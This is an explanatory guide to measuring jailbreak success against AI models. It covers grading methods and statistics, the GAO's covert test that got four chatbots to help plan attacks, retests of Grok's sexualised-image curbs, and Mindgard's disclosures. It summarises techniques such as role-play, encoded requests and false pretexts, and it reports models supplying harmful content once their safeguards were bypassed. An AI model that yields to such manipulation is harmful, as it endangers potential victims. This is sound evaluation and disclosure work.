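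Nobody can now run the full o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 comparison through OpenAI's ordinary API, because o4-mini's shutdown date has passed. OpenAI plans to shut down the other three models on 11 December. A tester could instead compare GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which both date from 14 April 2025 and remain available until 14 January 2027, with GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. However, the GPT-4.1 models do not write out reasoning before they answer, so this comparison could not separate the effect of age from the effect of reasoning. The gpt-oss comparison has no deadline, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

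Testing models from other developers can show whether a problem is common across the industry, but it can't separate the effects of age and size in OpenAI's models. Testing Claude or Gemini with a jailbreak that works on OpenAI's models is also a replay, so it has the same bias.

### Record the conditions

In the API, a tester can choose the exact weights by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of the general name. The ChatGPT app gives less control. When GPT-6 arrived there, OpenAI moved users who had selected "Latest" to the new model. Old conversations can also continue on a newer model after OpenAI removes the original from the app. Each test should therefore start in a new conversation, and the tester should save the date, time and model name shown with each answer.

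The settings can also affect the answers. At launch, the GPT-5 API offered four levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to high, with medium as the default. The gpt-oss models have three levels, which the person running them sets with a sentence in the system prompt. The tester should use the default if there is one, since many users never change it, and then repeat part of the test at another level. The tester should also record the system prompt, any web search or other tools, the host and the maximum answer length.

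In the app, the type of account affects more than the choice of model. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant could process 16,000 tokens of conversation on a free account and 128,000 on a Pro account. In a long test, the model might therefore lose the beginning of the conversation on a free account when it could still use it on a Pro account. ChatGPT also applies a user's personal settings to every conversation, so a new, uncustomised account is the best starting point.

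Testers can then study how accounts affect the answers. States United's *AI and Elections* compared a free ChatGPT account, Google AI in a private browsing window, and Google AI on an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages. The tools did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website in any of the three conditions, so the problem was not limited to one kind of account.

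### What different testers can do

Journalists usually have the same access as other users, which suits a test of what the public can get from a model. They can also ask experts to read the answers and get a response from the developer. NBC News did both. But news tests are often small, and articles rarely include the settings another tester would need to repeat the test.

Campaign groups and research nonprofits can run larger tests and repeat them over time, and they often know the subject well. The think tank Demos, for instance, put 75 questions to five AI services during Scotland's 2026 election and found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers. But these groups choose questions that matter to their cause and may apply their own definition of harm. Readers can allow for this if the group publishes its questions and scoring rules.

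Academics are best placed to find out why a model fails. With open-weight models, they can control the training and collect millions of answers, as Chang and colleagues did. They can't do this with a commercial model because the developer keeps its weights and training data private. Academic work can also take so long that the tested version is no longer available when the results are published.

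Government institutes can sometimes get access that other testers can't, but only if developers cooperate. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Government auditors can also test covertly, using the same routes as the public.

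Testers can easily lose pre-release access to a model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release testing. Shortly before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

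On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico later reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro.

The interruption seems to have been short. On 12 October, Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relayed a report that the US government had withdrawn its request. The same month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access and that the agreements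 with developers are voluntary.

An institute that loses early access can still test a model after its public release, although it may need the developer's permission. Early access matters more for a model like Mythos 5.1, which is not publicly available. For older versions, early access is less important than continued testing. OpenAI told NBC News that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before its release in April 2025. Six months later, a public jailbreak worked on it almost every time.

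## Grading the answers and working out what the counts show

The tester has to decide which answers count as successful attacks, and that decision can halve the measured success rate. Mitra originally counted an attack on a Gemma model as successful whenever the answer was not a refusal, which gave a success rate of 68.7% against Gemma 3. In November 2026 Mitra recounted, requiring the answer to contain harmful content as well, and the rate fell to 33.7%.

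### What counts as a success

Counting non-refusals overstated harmful answers by a factor of 2 to 3 across the four Gemma generations, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for prompts replayed from one generation on another. About half of the prompts replayed on Gemma 1 avoided a refusal, but only 4.7% to 7.9% got harmful content. Copyright requests had a 100% success rate in every generation when non-refusals were counted, but only 16% to 34% when harmful answers were counted. The generations ranked in the same order under both counts, so counting non-refusals mainly exaggerated the amount of harm.

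The extra successes come from answers that neither refuse nor break the rule. The bookshop chatbot from the earlier example, trained never to reveal how a novel ends, might respond to a jailbreak by chatting about the author, inventing an ending or giving the real one. Only the last breaks the rule, though none of the three is a refusal.

A grader who reads only the first lines can also make the opposite mistake and count an answer as a refusal when it goes on to comply. The chatbot might decline to spoil the book and then name the murderer anyway. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls this "hedged compliance". When Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's harmful answers for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the request had asked for.

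JailMeter, the test by Huang and colleagues, counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets a complete, clear and relevant answer to the original question. They reason that a model with no refusal training would answer a forbidden question as fully as a harmless one.

To compare other grading methods, Huang and colleagues sent 660 jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o mini, discarded replies containing stock refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the remaining replies by hand. Their published accuracy figures imply that only 73 of the 330 (22%) met the criterion for success. One older method counted 305 successes, of which 72 were real. Another found none but was still right 77.9% of the time, because the other 257 replies were failures. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports how many successes the grader missed and how many failures it counted as successes.

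JailMeter's own grading program made nine mistakes on the same 330 replies. It splits each answer into pieces and grades only those that address the original question, to keep the padding a jailbreak produces from affecting the result. But its criterion can be too strict for checking content rules. An answer that gives four of the five steps in a dangerous procedure is incomplete, so JailMeter could count it as a failed jailbreak, although it may well break OpenAI's rule against detailed, actionable steps.

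Testers have to decide how to count such partial answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts "partially successful" answers as successes when it reduces the grades to two. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, instead scored refusal, evasion and harmful content separately when it tested 17 open-weight models, so readers can apply their own definition of success.

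Grading the answers strictly doesn't help if the questions were harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-read ten supposedly forbidden questions about political activities from an earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering one of the questions would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering the other two clearly would not.

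### People, one model or a panel

People are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they disagree too. Testers often measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each call half of the answers harmful. They would agree 50% of the time if they guessed at random. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

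*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAR.AI's graders labelled 600 answers, a fifth of them twice, and reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.80. They counted an answer as a success only if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the original goal. The graders were experts in attacking models, not in weapons or chemistry, so they could judge whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check, but not whether it was correct.

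Few testers can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most have a language model grade them. FAR.AI had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if all three scores passed a threshold. Compared with human labels, this method wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

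Errors of this kind distort low and high rates in opposite directions. If the true success rate is p, a grader with these error rates will report, on average:

reported rate = 0.764 × p + 0.023 × (1 − p)

A true rate of 1% is measured as 3.0%, because most of the flagged answers are false alarms. A true rate of 50% is measured as 39%, because missed successes outnumber false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. A tester comparing a weak old version with a strong new one would therefore measure a smaller difference than the true one.

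The grader's error rates may also differ between subjects and between the models being compared. FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the real successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if two models both have a true success rate of 50%, a grader that is right 80% of the time on each can still report 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more successes on the second. They cite a real case in which two automated graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm. Old and new versions often answer in different styles, so a tester should check the grader against human labels on each version separately.

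A second grader can show how unreliable a verdict is. Mitra's grader was a model with 8 billion weights, and a model with 70 billion confirmed 34 of the 46 answers it had rated harmful (74%). The two models agreed 96% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, but on harm their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.15. Kappa was this low partly because Mitra chose the 52 answers in this check for their high scores, so even unrelated verdicts would often have matched. The check also gives little evidence of how many harmful answers the small grader missed.

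A more capable grader is not always better. Huang and colleagues found that one grading method no longer detected any real successes when they used GPT-5.1 as the grader. The method requires answers to be convincing and specific, and they suggest that the stronger model applied this requirement too strictly. Some models also refuse to read harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a grading model modified not to refuse.

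Franco's panel of five models re-examined only the answers that another model had flagged during the attacks, and four of the five had to agree. The panel confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 flagged answers (47%). The share confirmed ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack and the model under attack. The lowest share came from one set of adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8. The published counts imply that, without the panel, Franco would have reported a success rate of about 49% for those attacks instead of 7.7%.

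The five judges were far from interchangeable. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Since Gemini accepted so few, most of the answers that survived must have had the votes of all four other judges. The number of votes required makes a large difference to the results, which here cover the two kinds of attack that all three models faced:

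| Model | One vote needed | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule, so that result does not depend on the threshold. But the panel could only remove false alarms, because it did not review harmful answers that the first scorer had missed. No humans checked a large sample of its verdicts.

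### How much a small count can show

Even with perfect grading, a test samples only some of the answers a model could give. NBC News got no forbidden answers from GPT-5 in 20 attempts, but that does not mean the true rate was zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

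p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

GPT-5 could therefore have answered up to about 14% of the time, using a one-sided 95% bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound, here 15%. To bring the bound below 1%, NBC News would have needed 299 refusals in a row.

For the two gpt-oss models, the count was 243 of 250, or 97.2%. The textbook margin of error works badly so close to 100% (for 0 of 20, it gives a margin of zero). A better choice is the Wilson interval, which FAR.AI also uses:

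[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.972, n is 250, and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The formula becomes (0.9797 ± 0.0218)/1.0154, which gives a range of 94.3% to 98.6%.

NBC News gave only percentages for o4-mini (93%) and GPT-5-mini (49%), so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for them. The interval around the 49% would run from 39% to 59% if it came from 100 attempts, but from 46% to 52% if it came from 1,000.

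These calculations treat the answers as independent, but answers to the same question tend to be similar. Suppose the 250 answers came from 50 questions asked five times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question. They would provide about as much information as 250/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 83 independent answers, and the interval would widen to between 91% and 99%. NBC News did not report how many different questions it asked.

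For the same reason, Mitra compared the Gemma models by whole runs of the search program. Each run produced many prompts, but these developed from one another, so three runs count as only three observations. The first version of the study reported that chance alone would produce some of the differences only about 3% of the time. That figure is below the 10% minimum explained earlier and came from a programming error.

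### Two versions, the same prompts

In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's report *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which Quinn describes, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts (52.5%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43.3%), a difference of 9.2 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.525 × 0.475/120 + 0.433 × 0.567/120) = 0.064

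Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 12.6 points, so the true difference could be between about −3 and +22 points. On this calculation, GPT-5 might have been much worse than GPT-4o or slightly better.

But the two models' answers were related, because both models got the same prompts. Some prompts are likely to get a harmful answer from both models and some from neither, and those prompts don't help show which model is worse. McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the prompts on which the models differed. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to have given the harmful answer to any of those prompts.

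Futurism and other outlets reported only totals, which show that GPT-5 failed alone on 11 more prompts than GPT-4o did. The result depends on how many prompts lie behind that difference. These are three of the possibilities:

| Only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer | Only GPT-4o gave a harmful answer | Chance of a split this uneven if the models were equally safe |
|---|---|---|
| 13 prompts | 2 prompts | 0.7% |
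| 18 prompts | 7 prompts | 4.3% |
| 31 prompts | 20 prompts | 16% |

All three rows fit the published totals, but the top row would be strong evidence that GPT-5 did worse on these prompts, and the bottom row would be weak evidence. A tester who sends the same prompts to two versions should therefore publish the result for each prompt, or at least these two counts.

### Telling a fix from chance

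Retesting after a developer announces a fix raises the same difficulty. On 14 January 2026, after a public outcry, xAI said it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Nine reporters then tested whether Grok would still make such images of people who had not consented (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)).

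The reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. On 27 and 28 January, after Reuters had asked the company for comment, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%).

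The success rate fell by 14 points, from 81.8% (45 of 55 requests) to 67.4% (29 of 43). The standard error of that difference is √(0.818 × 0.182/55 + 0.674 × 0.326/43) = 0.088, which gives a 95% margin of 17 points, so the true change could be anything from a 3-point rise to a 32-point fall. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 67%, Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round.

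A different mix of requests could also have changed the rate, so sending more requests would not have settled the cause. In 31 of the first round's 45 successful cases, for example, Grok had received a warning that the person was especially vulnerable. Sending identical requests in both rounds would have removed this problem and allowed a paired test. Reuters could not tell whether the model, the policy or chance explained the drop, and the company did not answer Reuters' questions about changes.

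The unsuccessful requests were also hard to interpret. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it did not respond, gave a generic error message or produced images of different people. If testers had counted only explicit refusals as failures, they would have reported a much higher success rate. Some errors may have been technical faults, so counting every error as a working safeguard might have given xAI undeserved credit.

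The evidence that Grok still produced these images is much clearer. Even in the second round, it did so for about two-thirds of the requests (Wilson interval 53% to 80%). The test shows that the problem persisted, but not whether it had shrunk.

### Small rates and repeated attempts

A low success rate can still matter if a user can keep trying. Fable 5's rate in Franco's test was about 2.7% per attempt. If 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

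1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰ = 0.42

That is 42%, and about 94% for 100 attempts. A published rate therefore means little unless the tester says how many attempts each request got. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The study took the best of 392 answers to each request for its own method, but only one answer for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

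They also found that repeating a plain request can work almost as well as an elaborate jailbreak. With its randomness set very high, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 83% of 160 plain requests at least once in 50 attempts. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the most successful scored 88% on the same model, although with a different grader.

The 42% figure is reasonable for 20 different requests picked at random from Franco's list. It may be far too high for one request tried 20 times, because some requests succeed more often than others. If 2.7% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average would still be 2.7%, but repeating a request 20 times would not improve its chance of success. Any variation in success rate between requests pulls the figure for repeated attempts below 42%, provided that the attempts at each request are independent.

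Repeated attempts are often not independent. When a model always picks its most probable next word, as in Mitra's tests, sending the same prompt again should give the same answer. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns from each refusal, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. But the easiest successes tend to come first. In Franco's adaptive search, more than half of the successes against Fable 5 came in the first of three rounds. Each of Franco's attempts could also include several prompts, so 2.7% is not the success rate of a single message. On a developer's own servers, repeated attempts may also get the account suspended.

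A tester can measure how much repetition helps by sending each request 20 times in separate conversations and reporting both the average success rate and the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

### What a published count must state

Readers can check and compare a result only if the tester publishes:

- the written rule, the definition of a success, and how the tester counted partial answers, hedged answers, empty replies and errors;
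- the number of successes and attempts for each version, with no pooling of different models;
- the number of different requests, the attempts at each, and whether a success means one attempt or the best of several;
- who or what graded the answers, and how many successes the grader missed or invented on each version, as judged by people;
- a 95% interval and the method used to calculate it;
- for versions that received the same requests, how many requests only one of them answered, counted separately for each version.

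## Publishing a test and weighing the developer's reply

On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814). Its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to provide information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. The GAO printed the four developers' replies alongside its findings. Other testers can expect similar replies, and some of the objections are much stronger than others.

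### The GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used US platforms. It wrote one scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and another about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, so investigators could not match a scenario with the platform they expected to handle it worst.

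In spring 2026, investigators posing as ordinary users tested the four platforms, all of which refused at first. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) describes how the investigators then used familiar kinds of jailbreak, including role-play, encoded requests, false reasons for asking and a gradual approach through harmless-looking steps. They got usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

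The investigators assembled attack plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They visited sites and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, to verify what they safely could. The GAO called the plans "largely viable", a judgment about whether the information could help someone plan an attack. It did not test every instruction or assess whether an attack would succeed.

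The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that matched no scheduled event. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, the GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the two platforms in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations" (invented facts). But only the bombing plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date seems to have come from one of those two platforms. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions.

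The safeguards worked some of the time. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh described a discussion with one company about more than 300 of the GAO's prompts. The company said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had received replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had seen them, and the GAO could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

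The GAO withheld its prompts and labelled the four platforms A to D in the detailed findings, so readers can't tell which chatbot gave which answers. This makes the findings harder for an attacker to use, but also less useful to a business choosing between the platforms.

### Objections to the method

Anthropic objected that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and had not given every platform the same scenario, so nobody could use the results to compare platforms. The GAO agreed. It had tested each platform only once, so even if it had failed to break one, that would not have shown that the platform was safer than the others.

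The objection does not affect the main finding, because one forbidden answer is enough to show that a gap exists. The four successes also give a rough idea of how hard the task was. If a test like this succeeded only half the time, four successes in a row would have about a 6% chance (0.5⁴). Investigators with the GAO's skills and patience would therefore probably succeed more often than not, though a novice might do much worse.

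Anthropic also pointed out that the GAO had no baseline, a measure of what the same people could have found without a chatbot. A test without one cannot measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other sources. To measure it, the GAO could have given the same scenario to 40 people, half using only a search engine and half using a search engine and a chatbot. Experts would then have graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

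The GAO accepted that such a comparison would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure whether chatbots make planning faster. Cybernews wrote that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. The GAO's test cannot support that claim because it did not measure how long the work would have taken without the chatbots.

Uplift determines how dangerous an answer is, but not whether it breaks the content rules. A model that supplies forbidden instructions breaks the rules even if a library holds the same instructions. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the GAO's findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

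OpenAI mainly objected that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and the GAO's own analysis. The objection is serious because the investigators did combine all of these. Suppose a customer names the murderer to the bookshop chatbot described earlier, which must not reveal how a novel ends, and the chatbot agrees. The chatbot has broken its rule, but the name came from the customer, so a report that the chatbot "named the murderer" would exaggerate what it gave away.

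In response, the GAO pointed to the description of its method and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That supports the finding that ChatGPT had a gap, but readers can't tell from it how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. A tester can prevent this kind of dispute by keeping the full conversation and marking where each detail in the final account came from. If the conversation is too dangerous to publish, an outside expert can check the marked copy in confidence and publish a verdict.

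The developer also needs that record. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". OpenAI evidently had the requests that had been sent to ChatGPT, since it later ran them on another model.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that its moderation varies by type of account, and that the paid US accounts in the test pose less risk than free or foreign ones. The results may therefore not apply to free accounts, though the GAO could have checked this by repeating some of the conversations on one. But someone planning an attack in the United States can easily buy a subscription, so the GAO tested a kind of account that such a person would be likely to use, and that SpaceXAI may check less strictly.

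Google cited its policy against generating content that enables dangerous activities and said it expects users to follow it. The investigators broke that usage policy, as an attacker would, but this does not affect whether Gemini followed the rules for its own answers.

### When the developer says the version is out of date

All four companies also said their products had improved since the tests. Google said the tests had used earlier models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the tests had been run months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since made "considerable safety improvements", according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

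The companies are right that time had passed since the tests. The GAO tested the platforms in spring, dated its report 16 October and released it a month later. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September. Developers release models so often that they can make this reply to almost any careful test.

A version that is no longer the default may still be in use. Homeland Security News Wire lists the models the GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. "The GPT-5 series" could mean any of several versions, so a business that still uses GPT-5.1 through the API cannot tell whether the GAO's result applies to its product.

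A reader weighing the developer's reply needs to know which version the tester used, whether people can still reach it by any route, and whether the improvements the developer describes apply to it. SpaceXAI, for example, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology, including model training and the moderation of hostile prompts. The improved moderation could protect an older Grok model if the company extended it to that model, but better training for newer models would not change the older model's weights.

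The newer version may have its own gaps from the start. In its 2025 overview of AI misuse, the GAO mentioned researchers who said they had bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

### What OpenAI's replay showed

To support its claim of improvement, OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the GAO's conversations and judged that three fell short of its policies. It then replayed the requests behind all 325 on GPT-6 Astra. The new model refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses, and it generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI ran and graded the replay itself, and the GAO's report contains no independent check of it.

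Even without the replay, the review of the original responses shows that ChatGPT broke the rules, by OpenAI's own standards, in three of 325, or 0.9%. That low rate is compatible with the GAO's finding, because an attacker may need only a few forbidden answers and can ignore the refusals.

Grading responses one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. A user could ask for ten pieces of information that are harmless separately but together make a dangerous plan. OpenAI told the GAO that, under its Model Spec, models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context. To apply that rule, a grader has to read each response with everything before it. The tester should also report whether they achieved their aim over the whole conversation, as the GAO did.

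Astra's refusals suggest that the three requests no longer work as written, but they are weak evidence if OpenAI sent each request only once. A model that still answered such requests 30% of the time would refuse all three 34% of the time (0.7³). Sending each request 20 times in separate conversations would give a much clearer result.

More repetitions would not fix the main weakness of the replay, which comes from the way the investigators worked. They changed their approach when ChatGPT refused, so many of their messages depended on what it had just written. There are two ways to replay such a conversation:

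- OpenAI could give Astra the old conversation up to a certain point and ask for the next reply. Astra would then be continuing from ChatGPT's answers, which it might never have given itself.
- OpenAI could start a new conversation and send the investigators' messages in order. As soon as Astra answered differently from ChatGPT, the next message would no longer fit.

Neither method includes a person who reads Astra's refusal and tries something else, as a determined attacker would. The replayed requests also came from a search for ChatGPT's weaknesses rather than Astra's. In Mitra's tests of Gemma models, this kind of selection made newer versions look much safer than they were.

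An increase in refusals is also hard to interpret without knowing which requests Astra refused. The company that discussed more than 300 prompts with Walsh was probably OpenAI, given the similar number, and it considered about a third of the answers harmless. Refusing those requests could be sensible if the conversation had already revealed a plan to hurt people, or it could mean the new model turns down ordinary questions. OpenAI would have to publish separate refusal counts for harmful and harmless requests to show which.

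OpenAI's own safety testing covers more than fixed prompts. Its system card for Astra has separate sections for static jailbreaks, which do not change in response to the model, and jailbreaks that take several turns.

Finding out whether GPT-6 Astra is harder to misuse than the versions the GAO tested would require a new adaptive test. For example, 12 investigators who had not taken part in the first test could each receive the same scenario and 12-hour limit. Six, chosen at random, would work on Astra and the other six on GPT-5.1, all through the API and without the old prompts. Experts who did not know which model had produced the answers would then judge whether each investigator had obtained usable information.

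If all six people using GPT-5.1 succeeded and only one of the six using Astra did, the test would be good evidence of improvement, since chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. If all 12 succeeded but those using Astra took twice as long, Astra would be harder to misuse but would still have the gap. Replaying the old requests can't distinguish between these outcomes, because Astra could refuse all of them in either case.

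### Who was exposed in the meantime

While the tested versions were still in use, any customer with similar skills could have done what the investigators did. Those most at risk were the possible victims of an attack, most of whom had no say in which chatbot the attacker used.

The GAO tested the platforms without telling the developers, and the developers' letters about the findings date from October. A developer may have closed some gaps by chance before then, for example with a new filter, but it could not fix them deliberately until it knew about them. Covert testing shows what an ordinary user would experience, but the gaps may stay open longer if the tester waits for the final report before telling the developer.

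Releasing a safer model reduces this risk less than the number of people who switch to it would suggest. Most customers switch because the new model is the default or works better, but an attacker has a reason to look for the version that refuses least, and can keep using it until the developer withdraws it or protects it better.

Some people planning violence consult chatbots. US authorities said that the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that authorities also said a suspect in the bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic that May had used an AI program, which they did not name. These reports do not establish that either program broke its developer's rules or provided more than a search engine would have. Both cases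 predate the models in the GAO's test.

The developer can best estimate how many people used a gap. It can search its records for conversations similar to the tester's and count the accounts that received forbidden answers. When a developer replies that a version is out of date, the tester should ask whether the developer has done this search and what it found.

### Deciding what to publish

The GAO had what Walsh called "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release its findings. Walsh told Cybernews that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

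Another US government study did stay unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The institute declined to comment.

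The developers had representatives at the event, so they could learn about their own systems' weaknesses, but their customers could not. One of the systems tested was Meta's open-weight Llama, which gave information about joining terrorist groups when users asked in certain languages other than English. A business running its own copy of Llama would have needed to know this to add a filter for those languages, because Meta could not change that copy.

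A tester can usually warn the public without publishing the jailbreak. Readers need to know the model version, the dates, how the tester accessed the model, the subject, the general kind of jailbreak and the counts. The developer also needs the exact prompts and answers, which the tester can send privately. Withholding a prompt achieves less if readers can easily reconstruct it from the published description, so the tester should ask a colleague who has not seen the prompt to try recreating it from the draft.

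### Mindgard's reports to OpenAI and SpaceXAI

In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security company, examined a popular prompt for making odd, humorous pictures with ChatGPT. A slightly altered version produced graphic violent and sexual images, although it did not ask for violence or sex. The model was GPT-5.4, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting.

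Mindgard told OpenAI that month and received an automated reply. OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, it said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but further small changes to the prompt's wording still worked.

Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* suggests that OpenAI had added a simple filter and left the model's underlying tendency unchanged. Mindgard could not see inside OpenAI's systems, but its results fit that explanation. A filter that recognises one prompt, or close copies of it, can miss a reworded version that has the same effect on the model.

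Mindgard had seen something similar before, when it found a way to make ChatGPT produce nude images of real people by inserting their faces. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the researchers told the BBC that another method still worked. The first row of the table appears to describe the same weakness, and its dates come from Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026).

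| Weakness | Found | Reported to the developer | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sexualised images of real and fictitious people | 1 January 2026 | 28 January | 19 February |
| ChatGPT: violent and sexual images from an altered prompt | Early May 2026 | May | June, by the BBC |
| Grok: similar images from the same prompt | 11 June 2026 | 12 June | 14 July |

Mindgard waited 22 days after reporting the first weakness before publishing it, and 32 days for the one in Grok. A fixed waiting period gives the developer time to respond but prevents it from delaying publication indefinitely. The tester should state the planned publication date in the first message. If the reply is automatic, as both OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's were, the tester should look for a named contact instead of assuming someone has read the report.

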